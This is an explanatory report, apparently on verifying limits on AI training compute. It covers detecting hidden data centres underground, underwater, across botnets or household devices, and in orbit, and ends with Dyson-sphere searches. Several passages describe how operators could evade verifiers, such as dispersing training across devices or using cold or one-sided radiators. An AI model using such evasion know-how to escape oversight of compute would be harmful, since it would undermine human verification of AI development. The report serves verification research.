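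Repairs might repeatedly expose a hidden site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would have about one every half hour. Project Natick's underwater servers failed an eighth as often as similar ones on land, probably because their pod contained dry nitrogen and no people. But nitrogen does not prevent faults in the optical links between chips, and technicians often fix those links by unplugging and cleaning them.

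An operator could install many spare chips and links instead of sending ships, but this would take money and time. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site makes sense only for a state that values secrecy far above efficiency. Their argument about construction has a large gap, because a state could finish the work before an agreement came into force or pass it off as an ordinary commercial project.

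### Underground and disguised sites

Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to choose an underground site or one that looks like an ordinary factory, because technicians could reach the machines. Such sites may be easier to find once they are running, but building them attracts less attention than a fleet of cable ships does.

Rock absorbs heat too slowly to cool a large underground site. Over 100 days, tunnel walls held 20 °C above the surrounding rock would absorb an average of about 20 watts per square metre, so a 10-megawatt site would need half a square kilometre of wall. Such a site therefore has to send nearly all its heat to the surface in air or water. A verifier can look for the outlets, as well as for signs of digging like those analysts saw at Iran's Fordow plant.

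Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from compressors and fans below ground. Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspected site rather than to find one, because they have to be near the site and the operator can dampen the vibration. Scher and Thiergart add that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from anything else underground.

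The operator of a disguised site can leave its heat and power use visible as long as they have an innocent explanation. Deliveries and staff look normal too. The verifier can still check whether the stated business would use that much power, but one mismatch will rarely be enough to show that the site is hiding computation.

### How clues combine

Several weak clues can together make a strong case. For each clue, the verifier estimates how often it would appear at a hidden site and how often at an innocent one, then divides the first figure by the second to get the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

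Suppose a country has 50,000 large industrial buildings, and one of them contains a hidden 10-megawatt site. The odds that any particular building contains it are about 1 to 50,000. The percentages below are invented.

| Clue | Chance at a hidden site | Chance at an innocent building | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady load that the stated business does not explain | 80% | 2% | 40 |
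| Far more cooling than such a building usually has | 70% | 1% | 70 |
| An owner with links to untraced chip purchases | 30% | 0.1% | 300 |

A building with the first two clues has odds of 2,800 to 50,000, or about 1 to 18. The third clue raises them to nearly 17 to 1, a probability of 94%.

This calculation treats the clues as independent, as Koopmanschap and Barten treat power records and images, but cold stores tend to have both a suspicious load and unusual cooling. If 20% of innocent buildings with a suspicious load also have unusual cooling, the second ratio falls from 70 to 3.5, and the final probability falls to 46%. Records of chip purchases are especially useful because a cold store would not be expected to appear in them.

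A search that finds nothing is evidence that there is no hidden site, but the strength of that evidence depends on the size of site the verifier is looking for. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden site. If the search would find such a site 90% of the time and finds nothing, that chance falls to about 2%. If the site is so small that the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%.

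### Chip records as a cap

Sales records limit how much an operator can hide, because someone must have sold the site its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a company. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the other 4.5 million.

A million H100s would draw about a gigawatt, roughly as much as Colossus 2 in Memphis, and at full speed could complete 10²⁶ operations in 28 hours. A cap of a million missing chips is therefore very loose on its own, but it becomes much tighter when the verifier also has satellites. An operator with all the missing chips would need more than a hundred sites to keep each one below 10,000 chips. Even if each site had a 90% chance of escaping notice, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would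 escape is about 0.003%.

Smuggling shows how uncertain the records are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is inferred to have been smuggled undetected.

Even small purchases of restricted chips matter if the threshold is low. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials. Fifty-six chips are a tiny fraction of millions, but if they were as fast as H100s and were all in one room, they would exceed the threshold in the draft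 by Scher and colleagues more than three times over.

Rodriguez and Cox summarise Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, which assumes that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare. Even if that is right, the remaining 1% of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000. Plan A relies on a secret project with smuggled chips being unable to keep up with the declared projects. That is reassuring if the concern is a race for the most capable system, but a secret project might still exceed a fixed limit on training without keeping up.

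Tracking every new chip would stop the hidden stock from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the verifier would then only need to search for chips that existed when the agreement began.

### Can a large site stay secret?

MIRI, the institute behind the draft by Scher and colleagues, argues that the draft's combination of audits, monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers would make large secret projects hard to hide. People are an important part of that case. If each person who knows about a site has an independent 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, a site known to 500 people has a 92% chance of exposure within the year, while a site known to 20 has a 10% chance. The chances are not independent in practice, though, because loyalty and fear affect a whole workforce at once. Baker and colleagues likewise say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many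 accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

On the other hand, a state may be able to hide even a large site, because it can order its utility to alter records, close its airspace and choose the staff. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to power a large site without using the grid. Foreign agencies can also photograph a large site without understanding it, as happened with Iraq's Tarmiya plant. Even where nobody is hiding anything, Epoch AI expects some data centres to be so obscure that it will find no news, rumours or database entries about them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

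The first argument looks stronger for a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents built after an agreement begins, because the operator would have to hide the chip purchases, construction, power supply, heat and staff. The second is more persuasive for a site that a state finished and stocked with chips before the agreement. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the verifier would depend almost entirely on informants and purchase records, regardless of when the operator built the site.

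## Computation spread across millions of ordinary devices

An operator could also do without a site by running a small part of the work on each of many computers already in homes and offices. No building would then have unusual cooling or an unusual electricity bill. Records of AI chip sales, which help a verifier find small sites, would not cover these machines. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, but warn that training methods that need less communication will shift work onto those chips.

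Some owners lend their machines willingly. *Go With The Flow* (2025) calls this volunteer computing and defines it as the use of spare capacity from independent participants around the world. Criminals use machines without permission by infecting them with malicious software. A network of infected machines is a botnet, and cryptojacking is the use of other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. In decentralised training, participants train an AI model together over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from large companies linking several of their own data centres, each of which is still a large site.

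### How far each form has grown

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates the movements of proteins for medical research, is the largest collaborative computing project so far. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That equals the combined rated speed of about 2,500 H100s. A hundred days at that rate would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit on training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. But the volunteers' computers worked on separate simulations and hardly needed to communicate, so Folding@home's peak doesn't show that the same machines could have trained a model.

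Botnets have reached similar numbers of machines. In 2019 French police and the security company Avast shut down Retadup, which had infected about 850,000 computers and used them mainly to mine cryptocurrency. Mining suits a botnet because each machine can make its guesses independently. Google said in 2025 that another botnet, BadBox 2.0, had infected more than ten million television boxes and similar devices. Its operators used them for advertising fraud and to relay internet traffic, both of which take little computing.

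Decentralised training has involved far fewer participants.

| Training run | Contributors at one time | Typical hardware of each | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 | 8 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 17 on average | At least 8 B200s | About 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | About 60 | One consumer or workstation chip | 3.1 × 10²² |

The figure for Covenant-72B uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of text. The model has 72 billion parameters, and Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Each contributor used eight B200s rather than household devices. Eight B200s have the computing capacity of about 18 H100s, so each contributor alone would exceed the draft treaty's threshold for mandatory monitoring.

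Pluralis-8B was trained on equipment closer to what households own. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research trained this 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days, with help from 330 outside machines that joined and left during training. The company accepted consumer and workstation graphics chips and one type of data-centre chip. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, while a home computer usually has 16 or 32, so many of the consumer chips were probably in servers. The whole network had a rated speed equal to about 40 H100s, and Pluralis's own machines supplied at least 30% of the computing capacity.

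More machines can take part when the work needs less communication. INTELLECT-2 used over 800 machines to improve an existing model by reinforcement learning. The model attempted many problems, software scored the attempts, and a smaller group of machines adjusted the model to favour the better ones. The scattered machines only had to generate attempts, which is inference, and they did four times as much computing as the machines that adjusted the model.

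Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs used a thousandth as much computing as the largest models, but were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. It doubts that decentralised runs will catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers will struggle to gather enough machines. But they could exceed a fixed limit without catching up. Covenant-72B used nearly half of the 10²⁴ operations that the draft treaty would allow, and Pluralis-8B passed the 10²² at which monitoring would begin.

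### Ten million devices on one grid

Suppose ten million homes each have a device drawing an extra 10 watts for hidden work. Together, the devices draw an extra 100 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. If each operation takes ten picojoules, ten times as much as on an H100, the devices perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is the rated speed of 10,000 H100s.

In a home that averages one kilowatt, the extra load is 1%. Over a day it comes to 0.24 kilowatt-hours, about what an electric kettle uses in seven minutes, and ordinary daily variation hides it. On a grid that supplies 50 gigawatts, the devices add 0.2%. Grid operators' next-day forecasts are commonly off by 1–3%, or 500 to 1,500 megawatts. An energy balance would not help either, because the households pay for the electricity and their meters record it.

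A utility with smart meters can average over many homes, which works well against variation that is peculiar to each home, such as a holiday or a visit from relatives. If this variation has a standard deviation of *σ* and the homes vary independently, the average over *n* homes has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*. With *σ* at 500 watts, 10 watts equals three standard deviations when

*n* = (3 × 500 / 10)² = 22,500.

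Many utilities have far more customers than that. But homes do not vary independently, because a cold evening, a public holiday or a football final changes demand in all of them at once. If *ρ* is the correlation between the loads of any two homes, the standard deviation of the average is

*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

As *n* grows, this approaches *σ*√*ρ*, and adding more homes cannot reduce it below that level. A correlation of 0.01 leaves 50 watts of shared variation, five times the 10-watt signal. For that signal to stand out at three standard deviations, *ρ* would have to be below about 0.00004.

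A utility can remove much of the shared variation by correcting for temperature, season and day of the week. The correction would have to predict, to within about 0.3%, what average demand would be without the devices, and there is no clean record of that demand. If the devices were running before the verifier started, their load is already in the baseline. If they appeared gradually, new heat pumps, electric cars and more efficient refrigerators could easily change household demand by more than 1% over the same period. Comparing homes with and without the devices would cancel the effect of weather, but the verifier would already need to know which homes have them.

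The devices could be detected if they all paused together. Covenant-72B's contributors calculated for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds. If ten million devices did the same in unison, the grid's load would dip by up to 100 megawatts every 21 minutes. A single dip would not be evidence of a hidden computation, but averaging the roughly 6,800 dips in a hundred days would shrink unrelated fluctuations about eightyfold. The signal depends on a shared schedule, as does the faster rhythm that a facility's power meter can pick up. Pluralis-8B's machines had no common pause because they kept calculating while they exchanged results.

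### What dispersal costs the operator

Slow home internet connections are the most obvious obstacle to training a model across ordinary devices. Chips in a data centre exchange gradients at every training step, but a home connection typically uploads only about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

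Developers deal with this by having the machines exchange less data. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, then shares only the total change to the model. Lidin and colleagues trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed the changes more than 146-fold, so their chips spent about 94% of the time calculating. Pluralis divided the model's layers among the machines, so that no machine had to hold the whole model, and compressed the data passing between them a hundredfold.

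The machines are also slower and less reliable. Pluralis recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days, and when many machines left at once, training took a few thousand steps to recover. Relative to its rated speed, the network processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s would have. This is a good result for such a mixed collection, but the company had turned away machines with less than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory or a download speed below 200 megabits a second. Most household devices would not meet those requirements. Volunteers have long trained smaller models on weaker equipment. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an earlier run that volunteers finished in 22 days. A standard server with eight V100 chips, an older NVIDIA model, would have taken over three months.

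Training also becomes less efficient as the number of participants grows. In DiLoCo, going from one participant to eight worsens the model as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as many operations as a single data centre to train an equally good model. Extending the same trend to ten million participants gives a factor of about 23, but this is only a rough guide because no experiment has come near that number.

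Applying it to the ten million devices reduces their combined equivalent from 10,000 H100s to about 430. The devices would need 27 days to match a data-centre run of 10²⁴ operations and more than seven years to match one of 10²⁶. The smaller run would use about 65 gigawatt-hours, some 230 times as much as on H100s. Spreading the computation across households therefore uses far more energy but makes that use harder to notice, and the households pay for the electricity. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that every device is always on and can hold its share of the model.

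### Looking for the network instead of the heat

Devices training a model together must exchange data, and that traffic may be easier to notice than 10 watts of power use. A device that sent an average of one megabit a second would upload about 320 gigabytes a month, several times what an ordinary household uploads. An internet provider can measure that and see where the data goes, even if it cannot read the contents. Online backups and security cameras also upload a lot, so flagging homes by volume alone would produce many false alarms. Millions of homes exchanging data with one another, or with the same few servers, would be harder to explain.

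The devices also have to find each other. Pluralis's machines did this through a shared directory that each one kept updating. The company tracked its network by adding a monitoring program that read the directory as any participant could, and an inspector who joined such a network could do much the same. Covenant-72B used a public blockchain to coordinate its contributors, so Lidin and colleagues could count at least 70 over the whole run. A secret project would publish less than these two deliberately public ones, but its machines would still need some way to receive work and return results.

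Investigators can take over a whole network through the link between the infected machines and their control server, without needing to measure the machines' power use. Avast studied the Retadup program and found a flaw in how it communicated with its control server. Police obtained access to the server, which was in France, and replaced it with one that made the infected machines delete the program.

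Investigators can recover the program, the addresses it contacts and perhaps part of a model from a single seized or donated device. An operator using ten million devices would find it hard to keep every one of them from investigators. If only one owner in 100,000 noticed something odd and gave the machine to a specialist, specialists would have a hundred machines to examine. The part of the model might reveal little, since each machine in Pluralis's run held only one of seven sections, but it should be enough to tell training from mining.

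People can also expose the computation. An operator who recruits volunteers has to tell them something, and some will talk. One who uses infected machines avoids that risk but attracts security companies, which look for malicious software every day and publish what they find. A state could probably keep a programme secret for longer on machines it already owned, such as those in schools and government offices, but there would be far fewer than ten million of them.

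### The price of watching every home

Physical detection could still work on a home that did a large share of the computing. One high-end graphics chip running constantly draws roughly 500 watts, half as much as the average home in the example, but electric heaters and car chargers draw more. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied once to each of about 130 million American households, would flag about 1.3 million innocent ones.

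Police in the United States have already tried such searches to find lamps used to grow cannabis indoors. The EFF, a digital rights group that represented residents who sued, says that for more than a decade the electricity utility in Sacramento, California, searched the records of all its 650,000 customers at the request of police and gave them more than 33,000 tips about high consumption. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the utility's own analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain such use. In 2014 the threshold for suspicion was 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 9.6 kilowatts, which would miss a home with several H100s. The threshold was later lowered, and more ordinary homes came under suspicion.

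A California court ended the programme because it violated a state law on the privacy of electricity data. The court held that regular requests for everyone's records, without any report of a crime, did not count as an investigation. It dismissed a separate claim under the state constitution.

American constitutional law also treats heat from a home as private. In 1992 federal agents in Oregon pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's house from a car and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. They used this, along with informants' tips and electricity bills, to get a warrant, and found more than 100 cannabis plants. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the scan was itself a search, and presumptively unreasonable without a warrant, because it used a device not in general public use to learn what would otherwise have required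 entering the home. The majority rejected the government's argument that the camera recorded only heat from the outside of the building and showed nothing intimate, answering that in a home "all details are intimate details". It distinguished an earlier case in which the court had allowed enhanced aerial photography of a chemical plant, so the ruling protects a house much more than a data centre.

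In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning to electricity. The city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes, which can show when people sleep, eat or go out. The judges decided that collecting the data was a search, but a reasonable one, because the utility needed the data to run the grid and promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. They warned that they might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or if officials outside the utility could get them more easily, and investigators looking for hidden computing would probably want both.

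The protection may weaken as the technology spreads. Lawfare notes that the court's ruling that the collection is a search applies only until smart meters come into general public use, and most American homes now have one. A government could also change the law or ask households for consent. It would then be collecting detailed records of when millions of people are at home, but those records are unlikely to reveal the 10-watt load it is looking for.

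## Heat from computers in orbit and around other stars

A computer in orbit has no electricity meter and no air or water to carry away its heat. The heat can leave only as infrared light, from a surface called a radiator. This light is hard to hide, but sunlight also heats a satellite whose computers are switched off, so heat is weaker evidence of computing in orbit than on the ground.

### How large a radiator has to be

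The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

*P* = *εσAT*⁴.

A surface radiates power equal to *σT*⁴, the formula for thermal cameras, multiplied by its area, *A*, and its emissivity, *ε*, the fraction of a perfect emitter's output that it radiates. At 300 kelvin and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre radiates 413 watts, so a satellite shedding one megawatt needs 2,420 square metres of radiating surface. A flat panel that radiates from both faces can provide this with an area of about 1,200 square metres, roughly that of an Olympic swimming pool.

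The heat a panel radiates per unit area varies with the fourth power of its temperature, so halving the temperature from 300 to 150 kelvin makes the required panel sixteen times as large. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that raising a radiator from 350 to 385 kelvin shrinks it by a factor of 1.46. But hotter chips leak more current and wear out sooner, according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

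Real radiators also absorb sunlight and infrared from the Earth. If each face absorbs an average of 100 watts per square metre, its net loss falls to 313 watts per square metre, and the panel needed to radiate away one megawatt grows to about 1,600 square metres.

### Orbital computing in late 2026

Companies have so far tested orbital computing only on a small scale. Google launched a satellite for its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026 and will experiment with it for a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*. The start-up Starcloud raised $250 million in August to run AI inference in orbit. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, expects Starcloud's main difficulty to be booking launches after the Falcon 9 rocket retires in 2028.

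SpaceX has much larger plans. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes AI1, a 150-kilowatt computing satellite whose design the company revealed in June. It could power up to 150 H100s at about one kilowatt each, nine times the capacity at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. SpaceX eventually wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing satellites a year, according to Heatmap News' *The People Who Want Data Centers … in Space!* (2026). That would take nearly 670,000 satellites the size of AI1 each year. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that SpaceX has filed with American regulators for a million satellites and that Blue Origin has filed for 51,600.

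### What an observer can see

A computing satellite is conspicuous mainly because of its solar panels. Sunlight near the Earth delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so a square metre of 25% efficient cells produces about 340 watts, and one megawatt takes about 2,900 square metres. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) estimates that a much larger design, an orbital data centre with 16 square kilometres of panels, would be visible to the naked eye under a dark sky when lit only by moonlight.

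Large satellite constellations would be easy to detect, which worries astronomers but might help a verifier. In *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers*, Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026) simulated about a million such satellites and found that they would raise the brightness of a moonless sky near twilight by more than 1,000%. In *Rings in the Sky*, Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026) warn that without limits on brightness or numbers, visible satellites could outnumber visible stars at certain times of night. They also expect the satellites to be persistent sources of infrared and radio waves.

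Radar works by day and through cloud. Surveillance radars routinely track objects in low orbit only about 10 centimetres across, and a few can image a satellite's shape. Early-warning satellites also detect the heat of rocket launches. It is therefore nearly impossible to hide the existence of a large orbital site, although a verifier might struggle to pick out the one satellite that breaks the rules among a million similar ones.

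The heat itself is easy to detect. A satellite that radiates one megawatt at 300 kelvin from 500 kilometres up delivers an average of 0.3 microwatts per square metre to the ground. Between 8 and 13 micrometres, where the atmosphere is fairly transparent, the satellite delivers about 20,000 times as much power as the star Vega. A flat radiator seen edge-on would look much fainter.

Estimating a satellite's power from its appearance is less reliable. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) calculates that a Starlink V2 mini, a communications satellite with an assumed 40 kilowatts of power, would need 19 square metres of two-sided radiator at 370 kelvin. In images, the radiators look two to three times smaller than that. The difference may arise because the solar cells are less efficient than assumed, the batteries store some of the power, or fins add radiating surface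 not visible in the images.

### Power collected and power used

A building on the ground that gives off 10 megawatts of heat is using 10 megawatts of power that somebody is paying for. A satellite, however, receives sunlight whether or not its operator uses it. When its computers run, part of the absorbed energy becomes electricity, passes through the chips and ends up as heat. When they are off, the same energy stays in the solar panels as heat. The satellite has to radiate all of it in either case, so its total heat shows only how much power it collects. This sets an upper limit on the computation but does not show that any took place.

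The temperatures of the different parts are more informative. Suppose the panels absorb 90% of the incoming sunlight, including 25% that they turn into electricity, and radiate from both faces with an emissivity of 0.9. The panels are at about 305 kelvin and the separate radiator is warm while the computers run, but the panels warm to about 331 kelvin and the radiator cools when the computers are off. A telescope with a 60-centimetre mirror could in principle distinguish the panels from the radiator on a satellite 500 kilometres away if they were 10 metres apart. However, any other equipment that used the same power, such as an electric heater, would warm the radiator just as much as the computers.

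The comparison also depends on the satellite's layout. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite made of thousands of panels, each with solar cells on one side, a radiator on the other and chips in between. The design is meant to save weight, but it would also remove most of the evidence of computing, because the heat leaves from the same place whether the chips are working or idle.

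A verifier could also watch how a satellite cools as it passes through the Earth's shadow. It collects no sunlight there, so any sustained heat must come from its batteries, and an idle satellite should cool faster than a busy one. This would not work for the 16-megawatt design, which would follow the line between day and night and stay in sunlight all year. Operators have a good commercial reason to choose such an orbit, since a satellite there needs fewer batteries.

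A satellite's communications may help identify the kind of computing it does. A satellite that answers users' questions has to exchange data with the ground continually, while satellites that train a model together mostly exchange data with one another. A listener can detect radio links even if the messages are encrypted, but a laser link's beam is so narrow that almost no one outside its path can detect it. The European radio telescope LOFAR has also recorded unintended radio noise from satellites, but the recordings do not show whether that noise changes with the work a satellite's chips are doing.

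Inspectors would have their best chance to examine a satellite's hardware before launch, when they could count the chips and attach their own power meter. After launch, the satellite would be hard for them to reach, but just as hard for an operator who wanted to add chips or tamper with the meter.

### Colder and one-sided radiators

An operator could make the heat harder to detect by using a colder radiator, which gives off the same total power at longer wavelengths. At 150 kelvin, the radiation peaks near 19 micrometres instead of 10, and ground telescopes would receive about a sixth as much in the range they detect best. But the radiator would need sixteen times the area, which makes it easier to find by reflected sunlight or radar.

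A radiator this cold barely works in low orbit because it emits 26 watts per square metre, while a side facing the Earth receives about 200 watts per square metre of infrared emitted by the planet. The operator would have to keep the panel edge-on to the Earth or move the satellite much further away.

A one-sided radiator that faces away from the Earth would hide most of its heat from the ground. It needs twice the panel area of a two-sided one, about 2,400 square metres for a megawatt, and a verifier's own satellites could still see it from above. A narrower beam needs even more area. A surface that radiates only within an angle *θ* of its axis emits sin²*θ* times as much per square metre as one at the same temperature that radiates over the whole hemisphere. Confining a megawatt to within 10 degrees at 300 kelvin would take 33 times the area, or about 80,000 square metres. Mirrors cannot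 get around this limit, because mirrors that did could also concentrate heat from a cool body onto a hotter one, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

### Dyson's proposal

The physicist Freeman Dyson applied the same reasoning to whole civilizations in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960). A civilization that kept expanding its use of energy might surround its star with structures that absorbed most of the light. The star would look dark, but the structures would have to emit as much power as the star, in infrared light at around 10 micrometres. Dyson proposed that astronomers look for such sources alongside their new searches for radio messages.

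Astronomers call these structures Dyson spheres, although a rigid shell would be unstable and most now imagine a swarm of satellites. Building one is far beyond human engineering. Humanity has put roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit, enough to block about 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light, according to Wright's *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023).

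A complete shell's temperature follows from setting the star's power, *L*, equal to what the outside of the shell radiates:

*L* = 4π*R*²*σT*⁴.

The Sun gives off 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts. A shell around it at the Earth's distance that absorbed all of this power would have a temperature of about 394 kelvin, hotter than boiling water. The temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance, so a shell ten times as far out would be at about 125 kelvin.

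### Shells used as computers

Wright asks how much computing such a shell could do if every erased bit cost the least heat that physics allows. If the star's surface is at temperature *T*∗, the number of bits the shell can erase each second is

*r* = (4/3) × *L* / (*kT* ln 2) × (1 − *T*/*T*∗).

The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of the energy that any engine working between those two temperatures could convert to work. The factor of 4/3 comes from thermal radiation carrying away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into surroundings at temperature *T*. The average energy used per bit is therefore slightly below the Landauer limit for the shell's surface temperature. Wright argues that this is consistent with Landauer's principle, because the machine can release some of its heat into parts of the spectrum that are effectively colder than the surface.

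For a shell around the Sun, the formula gives about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second at the Earth's distance and 4.2 × 10⁴⁷ at ten times that distance. The larger shell has a hundred times the area but does only about three times as much computing. Doubling a shell's mass increases its computing rate by about 20%. Wright concludes that builders who were short of material would prefer small, hot shells. If they had too little to capture most of the starlight, they would do best to put it as close to the star as the hardware could survive. The shells' waste heat might then appear as near-infrared or even visible light.

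Nested shells around a star compute no faster than the outer shell would alone, contrary to a popular idea. In the 1990s Robert Bradbury imagined a "Matrioshka brain", a set of such shells in which each computes with the waste heat of the one inside it. Suppose the star is at *T*∗, the inner shell at *T*₁ and the outer one at *T*₂. Leaving out the constants, the inner shell's rate is 1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*∗ and the outer shell's is 1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁. The total is 1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*∗, the same as for the outer shell alone. If the engines fall short of the Carnot efficiency, the inner shell lowers the total.

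The result holds only for computers at the Landauer limit. If a computer uses the same energy per operation at any temperature, the amount of computing it can do depends on the power available to it. Nesting then helps because each shell can reuse the energy before passing it on. Wright calculates that five shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin could together use 3.6 times the star's output. Almost all the heat would finally leave at 10 kelvin and be very hard to detect.

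Like a satellite's heat, a shell's heat shows how much power it collects but not what the power is used for. Wright finds that a shell of computers would have the same temperature as a shell of habitats, because both turn all the energy they absorb into heat. A shell that beamed its energy away as radio waves would be colder. In the ideal case, such a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be at about 161 kelvin and release less than 3% of the Sun's power as heat. A shell of computers could not hide this way, because it has to release the energy it uses as heat.

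### Searching galaxies

Early searches used IRAS, an infrared satellite launched in 1983. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, describe a study of 11,000 IRAS sources that left only a few weak candidates. The one with the smoothest spectrum was probably a distant red giant. Another series of searches found no nearly complete shell around any of 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light-years.

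Griffith and colleagues looked at whole galaxies instead. A species able to travel between stars might spread through its galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age, in which case most galaxies should be either empty or fully settled. They used WISE, a NASA telescope that mapped the sky in 2010 at four infrared wavelengths and was about a thousand times as sensitive as IRAS. About 100,000 galaxies appeared larger than points of light in its images, which made them easier to tell apart from dusty stars and very distant objects.

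None of the galaxies turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared to be consistent with more than 50%, but this is an upper limit, because dust also absorbs starlight and emits it again in the infrared, as a shell would. One of the fifty, Arp 220, is full of dust and newly formed stars. The search is much more sensitive in galaxies without dust, where waste heat equal to a few per cent of the starlight would be noticeable.

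### Seven candidates and their neighbours

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for partial shells around individual stars in our galaxy. In *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues combined WISE data with two catalogues of visible and near-infrared light, and compared each star with models in which a shell dimmed the star and radiated heat.

| Stage of the search | Stars left |
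|---|---|
| Within 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light-years) | About 5 million |
| WISE detected light at 12 and 22 micrometres | About 320,000 |
| Brightness fits a star with a partial shell | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty nebula | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, a companion star or similar problems | 5,137 |
| Clear enough signal | 368 |
| Passed inspection by eye | 7 |

Of the last 368 candidates, 328 were blends, in which light from a neighbouring source had mixed with the star's. The seven candidates left at the end were all small, dim stars called red dwarfs. A shell at 100 to 275 kelvin that captured 3–16% of the starlight would explain the infrared from each one. In *Project Hephaistos* (2026), Korn, Suazo and colleagues later found nothing unusual about the stars themselves and added three weaker candidates.

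Soon after the list appeared, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) raised doubts about candidates A, B and G by reporting radio sources within about 5 arcseconds of them (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Red dwarfs seldom give off steady radio waves that telescopes can detect. Sharper radio images of G in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) showed no radio emission from the star, but did show an active galactic nucleus, the bright surroundings of a giant black hole in a distant galaxy. Dust can hide such a nucleus in visible light while glowing brightly in the infrared.

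In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then checked whether the infrared came from each star's exact position. They found clear contamination for candidates B and C, suggestive evidence of it for A, and marginal evidence for E and F. Candidate D still appeared uncontaminated.

Images from the James Webb Space Telescope, reported in *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026), show a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each of the candidate stars D and E. These images are much sharper than those from WISE, which blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres. At 15 micrometres, star D supplied only about 2% of the light, and neither star showed any sign of extra infrared of its own. Five of the seven candidates therefore have a clear explanation,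 and A and F are probably similar cases.

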